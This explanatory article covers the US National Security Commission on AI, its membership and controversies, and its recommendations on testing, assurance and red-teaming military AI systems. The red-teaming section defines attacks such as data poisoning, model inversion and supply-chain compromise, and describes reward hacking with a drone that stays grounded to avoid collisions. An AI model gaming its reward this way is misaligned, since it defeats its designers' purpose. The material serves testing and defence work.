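# The US National Security Commission on AI and Government Capacity to Test AI Systems

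## The Commission and the vocabulary of defense testing

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI, or the Commission) was an independent 15-member federal commission that Congress created to recommend how the United States should develop artificial intelligence (AI) for national security and defense. It worked from 2019 to 2021. In their final report, published in March 2021, the commissioners urged the government to adopt AI quickly and warned that the government could not yet tell whether its AI systems would work as intended. They asked for new testing methods, test infrastructure in the Department of Defense, measurement standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, part of the Commerce Department), and technical staff to run the tests.

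The commissioners were thinking mainly of military and intelligence systems. In 2023 the government announced a US AI Safety Institute at NIST, known since 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to test the general-purpose models that companies sell to the public. How much the Commission influenced that work depends on what the commissioners meant by testing. They took much of their vocabulary from weapons testing.

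### Mandate and members

Congress created the Commission through section 1051 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, one of the annual laws that set defense policy. Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, was the key lawmaker behind the provision, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). According to NSCAI's *Final Report*, Congress wanted advice on competitiveness, research, the workforce, data standards, ethics and the risks of military use, a list that does not include testing.

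Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Secretary of Defense chose two, and the Secretary of Commerce chose one. Because Congress had placed the Commission in the executive branch, these appointments left its legal position unclear from the start. President Donald Trump (2018), in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, welcomed the Commission but objected that a body with so many congressional appointees could not constitutionally be part of the executive branch, and said the administration would treat it as separate.

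Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the Commission, and Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, was vice chair. NSCAI's *Commissioner Bios* lists four more members with senior posts at large technology companies: Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon Web Services; Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft; and Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google Cloud. Christopher Darby ran In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Gilman Louie, In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, had become a venture capitalist.

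Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Kenneth Ford of the Institute for Human & Machine Cognition and William Mark of SRI International came from research organizations. José-Marie Griffiths was president of Dakota State University. Jason Matheny directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had earlier headed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. Mignon Clyburn had served on the Federal Communications Commission. Katharina McFarland, a former assistant secretary of defense for acquisition, had a background in testing and had won the Navy's Civilian Tester of the Year Award. She also sat on the board of the defense contractor SAIC.

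### Two years of work and a 756-page report

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) began work in March 2019. *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019), an article in the trade outlet C4ISRNET, described a commission that would finish by October 2020, but Congress later gave it another year. In November 2019 the commission published its *Interim Report* (2019), which included seven principles that all the commissioners agreed on. One was that adopting AI for national security is "an urgent imperative". Another was that national security officials and AI ethicists both want safe, robust and reliable systems.

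During 2020, the commissioners sent recommendations to Congress and the President in quarterly memorandums. In the July memorandum, NSCAI (2020) called for a framework for testing AI in the Defense Department and for tools to set up new testbeds. A draft of the final report followed in January 2021. The commissioners approved the final version on March 1, 2021, and the Commission dissolved on October 1.

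The report is 756 pages long. Its 16 chapters are divided into two halves, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition". The accompanying Blueprints for Action break each broad recommendation into steps for particular agencies. The appendices contain a table of recommended funding and draft legislation that a congressional office could copy directly into a bill. Some of the Commission's earlier proposals had already become law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021.

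The Commission's overriding aim was speed. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House committees that the country "must act now to field AI systems". They wanted the Defense Department to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with common digital infrastructure, a trained workforce, faster purchasing and new concepts for fighting with AI. Work summarized the report as four pillars, which did not include testing: leadership, talent, hardware and investment (FedScoop, *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*).

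The Commission treated testing as a condition of adopting AI. In the seventh chapter of its report, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, it predicted that if AI systems often failed to work as designed, or behaved unpredictably when the stakes were high, leaders and operators would reject them, Congress would refuse to fund them, and the public would not support them. The government therefore needed "justified confidence", a phrase the Commission took from an international standard for systems and software. It means confidence based on evidence, with more evidence required when more depends on the system. For example, a tool that proposes targets needs more evidence than one that sorts maintenance records. AI assurance is the whole process of gathering this evidence and using it to argue that a system is fit for a stated use.

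The reasoning is practical, but someone who values testing because it leads to adoption has less reason to pay for it when leaders are willing to adopt AI systems without it.

### Criticism of the Commission

For its first year, the Commission met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, requested the Commission's records and access to its meetings in September 2019, and sued two weeks later. In December 2019, a federal judge found that the Commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee with a duty to meet in public. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument and held that the Commission was subject to both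 the Act and the open-meeting requirement for advisory committees. The Commission held its first live-streamed meeting the following month, on July 20, 2020, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020).

The commissioners defended their record on public access. NSCAI counted five public sessions with about 15 hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released on request, and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. All five sessions came after the June 2020 ruling.

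The commission's membership drew sharper objections. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, an analysis for EPIC, pointed out that executives of Google, Oracle and Amazon had helped write advice that their companies stood to profit from. According to VentureBeat, commissioners Moore and Horvitz abstained from voting on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Chapter 2 covers the digital foundations of future defense. Chapter 11 covers the expansion of AI research, including publicly funded cloud computing, a service that both their employers sell. VentureBeat reported no abstention on chapter 7, which contains the main testing recommendations.

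In 2022, after the Commission had closed, CNBC found that Schmidt and connected entities had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman, according to a passage quoted by Slashdot. Walter Shaub of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told CNBC that when leading such a commission, you "really shouldn't also be dipping your hand in the pot" (quoted in Newsio, 2022). A spokesperson answered that Schmidt had complied with every rule. CNBC saw no sign of a breach and noted that Congress had meant the Commission to draw on industry, according to the copy at Common Dreams (2024). The members knew the technology because they worked in the industry, but the public could not read the disclosures that would have shown their interests.

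Other critics objected to the report's content, including EPIC (2021), which complained that it contained no binding limits on the use of AI and no support for a ban on autonomous weapons. Schmidt and colleagues replied, in effect, that properly designed and tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human had authorized their use, and that the Pentagon's existing review procedures could ensure that they did. But in chapter 7 the same commissioners wrote that established testing methods could not provide the necessary assurance for AI. Weapons reviewers depend on test evidence, so the commissioners' confidence about weapons rested partly on methods that, by their own account, the government still had to develop.

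### Verification, validation and the two stages of defense testing

TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Testing produces data about a system, and evaluation compares those data with expected performance. Verification establishes whether the system meets its specification, and validation establishes whether it serves its purpose.

A contract might require a surveillance aircraft's camera pod to show a truck clearly from ten kilometers away. Engineers verify the pod by flying it at that distance past a truck parked on a test range. To validate it, they must find out whether aircrews can use it to locate enemy trucks that are hidden under netting and moved at night. The pod may meet every requirement in the contract and still be useless for that task if the contract's writers overlooked the netting.

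The Defense Department has traditionally divided this work into two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check a system and its parts against the design requirements while the design can still change. In operational testing, people like those who will use the system try to accomplish a mission with it, in conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. The camera pod's flight past the parked truck is developmental testing, and the night search by an ordinary crew is operational testing.

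The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study of AI testing in the Department of the Air Force, describes developmental and operational testing of aircraft as stages that do not overlap. An aircraft that passes developmental testing moves on to operational testing, and one that fails goes back to the designers. If it fails operational testing, it returns to developmental testing. If it passes, it is cleared for use, first with limited capability and then, sometimes years later, with full capability, at which point testing and development are complete.

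### Why learned systems strain these methods

If the pod also has software that finds trucks by itself, no programmer can write down what a truck looks like from every angle and in all weathers. Developers instead collect labeled images and train a model on them, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. They can specify an error rate, but they have no complete written rule for recognizing trucks to check the model against. Testers can count false positives (a barn taken for a truck) and false negatives (a missed truck), but they have more difficulty establishing where the model stops being reliable. NSCAI called such systems "brittle" near the limits of their competence and conceded that those limits are difficult to anticipate.

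An error rate also depends on the test data. Suppose nine in ten test images show desert and the rest show forest, and the model is right 99 percent of the time in desert and 60 percent in forest. Its overall score is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 60, or about 95 percent, but a unit that takes the pod to a forested country will get 60 percent accuracy from the same software. The National Academies committee considered it certain that models in the field will encounter conditions absent from their training data, and gave the example of a mislabeled object that feeds into a decision about what to strike.

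The usual remedy is to collect images from the new setting and retrain the model. But retraining can alter the model's behavior everywhere, including in the desert where it had already passed. Testers therefore have to check each new version under both the old and new conditions, so there is no longer a point at which testing is complete. Someone also has to record the sensor data from when the model failed and send it to wherever the retraining happens, and a forward base in wartime may not have the bandwidth. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this," and the committee found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for any of this work in 2023.

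Some of the problem predates AI. Ordinary software also changes after delivery, and the Air Force had begun moving to continuous development before AI made it necessary. The commissioners also granted that conventional software and human beings have limits of competence, but they claimed that science can explain less about when, why and how AI systems fail. This is a difference of degree, but NSCAI considered it large enough to conclude that "an entirely new type of TEVV will be needed".

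### Frontier model testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. People use the same model to write code, summarize contracts and plan experiments, so testers have no single mission against which to validate it. Much government interest is in dangerous-capability evaluations, in which testers try to establish whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon, whatever use its developer intends. These evaluations often use red teaming, in which a team deliberately tries to make the system fail or break its rules. Defense testers mostly want to know whether a system can do its job, whereas in a dangerous-capability evaluation success is the worrying result. If the model fails, testers have to judge whether it lacks the ability or their attempt to draw it out was too weak. The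 Commission started from "narrow" systems, which are built for particular tasks. In 2019 it chose to concentrate on these and to leave artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical ability to do all the intellectual work that people do, for later.

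## How the Commission said AI systems should be tested

The commissioners outlined their approach to testing in chapter 7 of the final report. A technical companion, the Key Considerations, gives the details and covers the whole life of a system, from the decision to build it to its maintenance in the field. It draws heavily on published machine-learning research and on engineering practice at companies such as Microsoft and Google.

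### How much confidence is enough

The phrase "justified confidence" comes from the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, which defines assurance as the "grounds" for such confidence. Those grounds must be stronger when more depends on a system, so NSCAI asked anyone about to use one, "In the given circumstance, how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?"

On this definition, a tester can judge only whether the evidence is strong enough for a particular use, not whether a system is trustworthy in general. NSCAI noted that people under-trust machines as well as over-trust them. An operator who ignores a reliable warning has misread the evidence as badly as one who obeys an unreliable warning. The commissioners expected some risk to remain after testing, and they wanted the people who accepted that risk to understand it.

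The practices meant to supply this evidence first appeared in NSCAI's *Second Quarter Recommendations* (2020), where the commissioners argued that agencies needed practical guidance for acting on AI principles they already agreed with. An abridged version became an appendix to the final report (NSCAI, *Appendices and Blueprints*). The fullest version, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), came out a month after that report and described the practices as "a floor, rather than a ceiling". Horvitz had chaired the Commission's group on ethics and responsible AI, whose other members were Matheny, Clyburn and Griffiths.

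NSCAI's *Key Considerations for Responsible Development & Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) was intended for the heads of every department and agency critical to national security, including the FBI and the Departments of Defense, Energy, State, and Health and Human Services. In the abridged July version, the commissioners wrote that agencies should hold the systems they buy to the same standards as the systems they build.

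### Intended use, failure modes and records

Before there is a system to test, Horvitz and colleagues ask developers to describe how people will use it, define what would count as success in the mission, and list the ways the system could fail and the harm each failure would do. Experts in the field where the system will be used should take part. The team should also judge whether the proposed technique is mature and whether outsiders can reproduce the published results behind it, because poor reproducibility is a known weakness of machine-learning research. If the requirements seem unachievable, officials should reconsider whether to use AI at all.

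The team also lists outcomes the system must never produce. Some come from policy and apply to every system, while others are specific to the system being developed. The Defense Department already used this two-level scheme for the safety of conventional systems.

Other outcomes are undesirable but unavoidable, so developers have to trade them off. Horvitz and colleagues give the example of a medical system that recommends treatment whenever its estimate of the probability of illness passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but also sends more healthy people for costly and possibly dangerous treatment. A higher threshold has the opposite effect. Testing can measure both kinds of error at every threshold, but it cannot show which threshold is right, because that depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Developers can often reduce both by spending more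 on data and modeling, so deciding how much to spend is also a value judgment. Horvitz and colleagues want developers to make these choices deliberately and record their reasons.

They ask for many other records:

- where the training and test data came from, who labeled them and how, and any cautions about reusing them;
- the algorithm, its intended uses, and its connections to other systems;
- the test methods, measures, thresholds and results, including whether the data were real or simulated;
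- the circumstances in which someone must retest or retrain the system.

A later user can check these records to see whether the evidence covers a new use. NSCAI suggested that agencies explore labels stating the narrow task that developers designed and tested a system for. Such labels might prevent a danger that Horvitz and colleagues call "off-label" use, a term from medicine.

Developers should also build logging into the system so that, if a soldier uses an AI-enabled weapon and the result violates the law of war, a military tribunal can re-create what happened. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledge that logging will make systems more expensive, but they consider the expense necessary. Logging also creates a security problem, since an adversary who gains access to the audit records could learn how the algorithm works and how to attack it.

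### Error rates on representative data

The basic measurement is a count of false positives and false negatives on data that represent the environment where people will use the system. Horvitz and colleagues advise testers to vary the data in realistic ways and to compare the results with the best current performance, which may be a human's. They caution that error rates are statistics over many cases and will differ with the setting and workload. They concede in a footnote that test data may never fully represent real use.

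An AI system can have a low overall error rate but a high one for one group of people. The Commission cited a commercial system that recommended which patients should receive extra care. It processed millions of Americans and substantially disadvantaged Black patients relative to white patients. The Commission saw a close parallel in a military program for identifying service members whose health might end their careers. It therefore wanted testers to measure fairness throughout development and use. Fairness has no single definition, and a system sometimes cannot satisfy two definitions at once, so the Commission said developers have to agree on one with the people affected and publish it.

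Test data can also mislead when they contain the right kinds of images in the wrong proportions. For example (the numbers are not the Commission's), a detector might find 90 percent of targets and wrongly flag 5 percent of other images. Testers try it on 1,000 images, 100 of which contain a target. In the field, only 10 images in 1,000 contain one.

| | Test | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a target | 100 | 10 |
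| Images without a target | 900 | 990 |
| Targets found (90%) | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms (5%) | 45 | 49.5 |
| Total flagged | 135 | 58.5 |
| Precision | 67% | 15% |

Precision, the share of flagged images that contain a target, is 90 out of 135 (67 percent) in the test and 9 out of 58.5 (about 15 percent) in the field. Both of the detector's error rates are the same as before, but the field has fewer targets and slightly more empty images that can raise false alarms. As a result, most alerts in the field are wrong, even though most were right in the test.

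In general, if a fraction *p* of images contain a target, the precision of this detector is 0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). To get back to 67 percent in the field, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.45 percent without missing any more targets. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more targets. Horvitz and colleagues want operators to learn about precision, recall (the share of targets found) and both error rates. An operator who knew only that the detector "finds 90 percent of targets" would not know how far to trust an alert.

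### Robustness, blind spots and the number of trials

Horvitz and colleagues note that engineers usually have to try an AI system to find out how well it performs, because they lack the theory to predict this. Kuntz (2025), in *How the Department of Defense Can Lead Responsibly*, found that the department still lacked tools to predict the accuracy and robustness of its algorithms.

The Commission said testers should explore the limits of a system's performance under both normal and abnormal conditions, and look for blind spots, the kinds of input that a system handles badly without any sign of a problem. Where failure would be especially harmful, testers should also check the safety mechanisms to confirm that the system will detect its own errors and either recover or switch to a simpler, more reliable mode.

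When trials are the main evidence, the number of trials limits how much confidence they can justify. A system that fails in 1 percent of cases has a 0.99^*n* chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure. For 100 trials that chance is 37 percent, so 100 trials without a failure are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent. For 300 trials it is 4.9 percent, and it would be lower still if the system failed more often. A tester who sees about 300 trials without a failure can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 percent.

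Stricter requirements take many more trials. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester also needs more trials to show that the rate is below 1 percent, 473 in all.

This calculation holds only if the trials are independent and the conditions match those in the field. Three hundred images of the same truck, taken on one flight, may provide little more evidence than one trial. Similarly, 300 successes in the desert don't show how well the system works in forests. If one in five field images shows a forest, and the system fails on 10 percent of those, its overall failure rate is at least 2 percent, double the limit the tester seemed to have established.

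### Operators and combined systems

Most AI systems work with people, and Horvitz and colleagues want testers to measure how well the human-machine team performs as well as the machine alone. A detector that scores well on its own can still make a team perform worse. In the field example above, an analyst would see five or six false alarms for every real target and might start dismissing alerts without looking at them.

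The opposite failure is automation bias, in which people trust a computer's output more than it deserves. Designers sometimes count on a human to catch the machine's mistakes, but people who have to confirm machine results often get into the habit of confirming them without scrutiny. A human in the loop is therefore a safeguard only if tests show that the person catches errors.

The interface matters too. Horvitz and colleagues cite research for the intelligence agencies in which the order of information alone changed how analysts interpreted it. Handing control to a person is another weak point, because someone who unexpectedly has to take over may freeze. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's submission to the Commission, gives the example of the crash of Air France flight 447, whose crew was ill-prepared to take over when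 the automated system disengaged.

To reduce these problems, Horvitz and colleagues recommend that systems show a confidence level for each result and warn the operator when conditions differ from those in training. The confidence levels should be well calibrated so that, for example, about 80 percent of the results reported with 80 percent confidence are correct. They also suggest that a second expert review a sample of the team's decisions.

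The Commission did not insist on human involvement in every decision. Since the 1980s the US military has had defensive systems that react to airborne threats faster than a person could. An operator cannot catch such a system's mistakes in time, so the evidence gathered before anyone switches it on matters more.

AI systems also work with one another. In one example, one system tracks and classifies objects, a second uses the results to rank targets, and a third matches weapons to them. The chain can fail even when each system works as designed, because each one depends on assumptions about its input. Even improving one system can cause a failure. A new classifier might be more accurate but more cautious, giving a truck a confidence score of 0.7 where the old one gave it 0.9. If the ranking system ignores everything below 0.8, the truck drops off the target list.

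Horvitz and colleagues therefore want testers to put stress on the connections between systems by using extreme inputs and deliberately violating each system's assumptions. They accept that this cannot cover every combination. In a joint operation, for instance, troops might connect an American system to an ally's system that its developers had never heard of. Someone then has to watch how the combination behaves in use.

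### Monitoring and retesting

Once a system is in use, Horvitz and colleagues want its users to record its performance continuously and check it against agreed limits, including limits on unfairness. Agencies should retest the system periodically, and especially when they move it to a new setting or give it a new kind of task. They should also retrain operators when developers update the model, because its behavior may have changed unexpectedly.

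Engineers have to decide which monitoring data are worth storing and transmitting, as they do with a flight recorder. NSCAI warned that monitoring equipment can give spies and saboteurs a new way into a system.

Monitoring can also show that something has changed without showing why. The detector flagged 135 of every 1,000 images in the test, but it flags 58 or 59 in the field. A monitor would pick up the drop straight away, but there are two possible explanations. Targets may have become rarer while the detector works as well as ever. Or there may still be 100 targets, but the detector now finds only 13 or 14 of them and the other 45 flags are false alarms. The number of flags does not show which explanation is right, so someone has to examine a sample of images by hand, including some that the detector did not flag.

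### Red teaming

Tests on representative data show how a system performs under ordinary conditions, but an adversary will look for conditions in which it fails. A red team looks for those conditions on the agency's behalf. Horvitz and colleagues divide machine-learning failures into intentional ones, which an attacker causes, and unintentional ones, and recommend red teaming for both.

Attackers can interfere with an AI system at several points. In data poisoning, they contaminate the data a model learns from. In model inversion, they recover hidden information about a model by sending it carefully chosen queries. In a supply-chain attack, they compromise a model while someone is downloading it. They can also feed false signals to sensors, or lure a system that learns by trial and reward into a state that suits them, which is called an "enchanting attack". Machine learning is especially vulnerable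 to these methods because models depend heavily on data and outsiders can often query a model many times to see how it responds.

The unintentional failures include several that were already familiar in research on AI safety:

- **Reward hacking:** a system earns the reward that its designers specified while defeating their purpose. For example, a drone that earns points for avoiding collisions might learn to stay on the ground.
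- **Side effects:** a system does harm that its objective does not take into account.
- **Distributional shift:** the system meets conditions unlike those in which its developers trained and tested it.
- **Natural adversarial examples:** ordinary inputs fool the model without any tampering.

Horvitz and colleagues took these examples from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and others, which Microsoft published. They also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and add the danger of a badly specified objective, which they compare to the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose spell does exactly what he asked and floods the house. NSCAI had already defined reward hacking and distributional shift for national security agencies in the July 2020 version.

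Horvitz and colleagues want red teams to guard against intentional failures by acting like attackers. They want the teams to be creative and persistent, target organizations as well as their systems, and try to make a system violate the rules for appropriate behavior. A team can test for violations only if someone has written the rules down, so this part of its work depends on the list of forbidden outcomes from the design stage.

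For unintentional failures, the Commission recommended testing a system under a thorough list of the realistic conditions it is likely to face. It also wanted agencies to keep an inventory of components from outside suppliers, with a plan for responding when someone finds a flaw in one. These steps are sensible, but they are closer to ordinary testing than to red teaming. A list can include only the conditions its writers thought of, and reward hacking is a problem because designers do not foresee it. The Commission suggested simulation and artificial data as aids but gave no method for provoking reward hacking or side effects on purpose.

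Few people had the skills to red-team AI systems in 2021, so Horvitz and colleagues suggested that AI projects share red teams across a military service, an intelligence agency or some larger part of the government.

The commissioners listed attacks on AI systems among five AI-related threats to the United States in *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the first chapter of NSCAI's final report. They wrote that engineers had usually treated the protection of AI systems as an afterthought. They cited a survey in which only three of 28 organizations had the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and an estimate that less than 1 percent of spending on AI research and development went to security. The survey was small, and neither figure was specific to national security agencies, but both supported the commissioners' view that the government could not simply copy good practice from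 industry.

One of the Commission's two recommendations was a National AI Assurance Framework, under which every agency would work out how an adversary could attack its important AI systems and how to detect, stop and repair the damage. The commissioners used "AI assurance" more narrowly than the international standard does, to mean the science of defending AI against attack. Under this definition, an agency could protect a detector from every known attack and still have no evidence that it works in forests.

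NSCAI's other recommendation was that the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence consider setting up communities of red-teaming experts to serve the whole government. The commissioners noted a similar proposal in *Building Trust Through Testing* (2020), by Michèle Flournoy and colleagues at the consulting firm WestExec Advisors. Flournoy and her colleagues wanted a single national red team, independent of the agencies it served, with enough intelligence expertise to imitate real adversaries in a simulated operation. NSCAI's looser arrangement would have been easier to set up, but the commissioners did not specify that the experts should be independent of the programs they tested.

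### Missing pass marks and weak enforcement

The Key Considerations set no numerical standards that a system must meet. Horvitz and colleagues ask developers to record which rates of false positives and false negatives are acceptable, and suggest that experts review the records. They do not require developers to set these limits before seeing the test results, and they do not specify what should happen to a system that exceeds them.

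The Montreal AI Ethics Institute raised related concerns in its January 2021 submission, based on staff analysis and a public workshop about the July 2020 version. It praised the Commission for focusing on practice when most of the 100 or more existing sets of AI principles gave few concrete details. But it wanted a measurable outcome for every metric and technical measure, partly because engineers who cannot tell whether they have succeeded may come to see responsible AI as an unsolvable problem and burn out.

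The institute also asked each agency to name the people in charge of the work, so that outsiders would know whom to hold accountable. It wanted to make consultation with affected groups a formal requirement and to give responsible AI its own mandatory line in agency budgets. It proposed more public benchmarks, modeled on NIST's tests of face recognition software, and a "bug bounty" program to collect reports of failures in one place. It also wanted case studies of failed techniques as well as successful ones.

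In the July 2020 version, NSCAI explained that it left the limits to agencies because they needed flexibility, since assessing and managing risk depends largely on context. In the detector example, a precision of 15 percent might be acceptable to a rescue team looking for survivors, if people check every alert, but it would be indefensible in a weapon that fires on every alert, so no single pass mark could suit both uses. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute partly agreed. It warned that too much prescription could hamper agencies, but that too much leeway would lead them to apply the practices inconsistently.

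But the argument from context only supports having different pass marks, and the commissioners could have asked for those without choosing the numbers themselves. They could have recommended that every program set its own pass marks before testing and have someone outside the program approve them. Otherwise, officials in a hurry to field a system can look at the results first and then decide that they are good enough. The commissioners were urging those officials to move quickly, so they had reason to worry about this.

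A better defense is that some of the necessary measures did not exist. Horvitz and colleagues list much of what was missing: agreed metrics for reliability and robustness, standards for testing both kinds of failure, model datasets for comparing systems, and standards for audit trails. The Commission wanted NIST to supply many of these. An agency could hardly set a pass mark for robustness without an agreed way to measure it. But testers already knew how to count false alarms and missed targets, so this defense does not excuse the lack of limits on those errors.

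The Commission was an advisory body and could not enforce its practices. Horvitz and colleagues ask agencies to create their own means of enforcement, including audits, special reviews of the riskiest systems, a way for employees to raise concerns, and appeals for people whom a system has harmed. Their April 2021 list begins with a full-time official for responsible AI in the senior leadership of every national security agency and military service. The abridged July 2020 list did not include this item, which partly meets the Montreal institute's request for named people in charge. According to NSCAI, only the Defense Department had such an official at the time.

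These officials would still work for the agencies whose systems they oversaw. Horvitz and colleagues conceded that self-assessment might not be enough and that no outside body existed specifically to oversee AI in national security. They hoped Congress would ask agency leaders critical questions, but they did not say who outside the agencies would examine the systems.

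## What the Defense Department was asked to build, and what it built

To follow the practices in the Key Considerations, an agency needs test ranges, software and rules for using them. In chapter 7 of the final report and its Blueprint for Action, NSCAI asked the Defense Department for a framework and culture of continuous testing, test tools that the whole department could use, ranges suited to AI, and a new way of writing requirements.

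### The four requests

The commissioners asked the military services to test systems continuously, during the writing of requirements, development, deployment, training and maintenance, and to monitor how the systems behave in operation. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the full version of the Air Force study, quotes the Blueprint's wording and endorses it. For the truck-finding camera pod, testers would comment on the requirements before anyone signed a contract, try each version of the model, and read the logs from the field.

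Shared tools would spare each program from writing its own software to run images through a model and count the errors. They would also make results easier to compare, since programs that use the same software count false alarms the same way.

The commissioners wanted the department to update or create "live, virtual, and constructive" ranges for AI. In a live test, real people operate real equipment, so a crew flies the pod over real trucks. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, so the crew sits in a simulator and searches computer-generated images. In a constructive test, a computer simulates both the people and the equipment. Testers can also mix the three, for example by flying a real aircraft over an empty range while its display shows simulated trucks. NSCAI expected these ranges to use digital twins, detailed computer models of particular physical systems, and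 warned that the department would need better digital infrastructure to run them.

MITRE's *T&E as a Continuum Background* explains that simulation helps because complex and sensitive systems are difficult to test live in the open air. Simulation also makes it easier to run enough trials. A crew flying four times a day would need 750 days to complete the roughly 3,000 trials needed to support a claimed failure rate below 0.1 percent. A constructive simulation might run 3,000 flights overnight, but they would be evidence about real trucks only if the simulated images resembled real ones in every respect that affects the model. Testers still need live flights to check the resemblance.

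One NSCAI request concerned requirements, the documents that testers test against. For major weapons, these came out of the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), a slow process in which officials fixed key performance figures while a system was still on paper. NSCAI wanted the services to have a process for writing "testable and verifiable AI requirement specifications" that described realistic performance. It also wanted test methods able to measure them, including for ethics, robustness and resistance to attack. For example, "The pod shall detect trucks reliably" would become testable if rewritten as "The pod shall find 90 percent of trucks under netting in forest, with at most one false alarm in 200 images," provided the testers had access to forest and netting.

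NSCAI added the requirements request after its January 2021 draft, which listed only continuous testing, tools and ranges. In that draft, it urged the department to adopt "a sweeping package of testing and evaluation processes, methods, and resources". In the final version, NSCAI asked for more but in milder language. It wanted the department to "tailor and develop" its policies and capabilities as the department's AI systems grew in number, scope and complexity. An official with few AI systems to test could read that as permission to wait, although ranges take years to build and testers need them before the systems arrive.

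The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Funding Recommendation Table* also gives no sum for Defense Department test tools or ranges that Congress could have put in a bill. Its only line for chapter 7 is $21.5 million a year for officials responsible for AI ethics and safety and their staff, spread over seven departments and agencies. The table also lists $100 million a year for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the office then in charge of spreading AI through the Defense Department, to buy and install commercial AI for business tasks, and $8 billion a year for the department's AI research and development. Some of the $8 billion could have paid for research on testing, and the commissioners described all their figures as initial estimates.

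### What was already under way

Some of what the Commission wanted already existed on a small scale. The department's best-known AI program, Project Maven, applied computer vision to drone video. The National Academies committee examined it as a case study and described a testing process close to the one the commissioners recommended.

Nobody had written formal requirements for how well Maven's models should perform, so the team searched the JCIDS databases for existing requirements from military users who wanted help with drone video. Once the team had matched a commercial algorithm to one of these requirements, the testers set measurable targets for the algorithm. They checked the quality of the data, then tested each model by itself, with other systems in a laboratory, and finally in flight. Users accepted a model if they and the Maven team agreed that it did well enough compared with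 the existing process, which did not use AI. After delivery, users' comments and new data from the field went into the next version.

Congress and the department had also begun to change the rules for software in general. Section 255 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 required the department to make testing part of software development instead of leaving it until the end. In 2020 the department exempted programs on its new software acquisition pathway from JCIDS. The commissioners were extending to AI an approach the department had already accepted, at least on paper, for ordinary software.

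The most direct sign of the Commission's influence predates its final report. According to a footnote in the January 2021 draft, two JAIC subcommittees, one on responsible AI and one on testing, had compared the department's practices with the Key Considerations to see which recommendations it already followed. They must have used the 2020 version. The footnote does not record what they found or whether any practices changed as a result.

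The Commission's phrase "justified confidence" also caught on. The National Academies' Board on Army Research and Development held a three-day workshop in September 2022 and published the proceedings as *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023). A federal official quoted by MeriTalk, a trade outlet, called establishing such confidence "the critical issue" in getting AI systems into wide use. The phrase's spread is weak evidence that officials changed how they work, because they can adopt it without paying for any tests.

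### Shared tools and the CDAO

The department came closest to meeting the request for shared tools. The JAIC's test division took over Maven's procedures and refined them. The JAIC also set up a "community of interest" for people testing AI across the department, and the National Academies committee credited it with improving the resources for AI testing in the two years before its 2023 study. In 2022 the department merged the JAIC into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which kept the test division.

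By 2023 the CDAO offered programs:

- test harnesses, which are software that feeds inputs to a model and records what comes out;
- the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a set of compatible programs for testing models and algorithms;
- purchase agreements for testing services;
- a red-teaming handbook, and playbooks on testing AI that the division was starting to publish;
- model documents, including a master test plan for an autonomous system;
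- assessments of algorithms, of the way people work with a system, and of its resistance to a red team.

This is a substantial collection for a year-old office, but programs did not have to use it. The committee said the Air Force could use these tools and should consider adopting them, and found that the Air Force's own testing of AI was still mostly improvised. The Federation of American Scientists later proposed, in *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, making one such practice, continuous benchmarking, standard across the department. Testers run every new version of a model through the same tasks and compare the scores to catch updates that made the model worse at something it used to do well.

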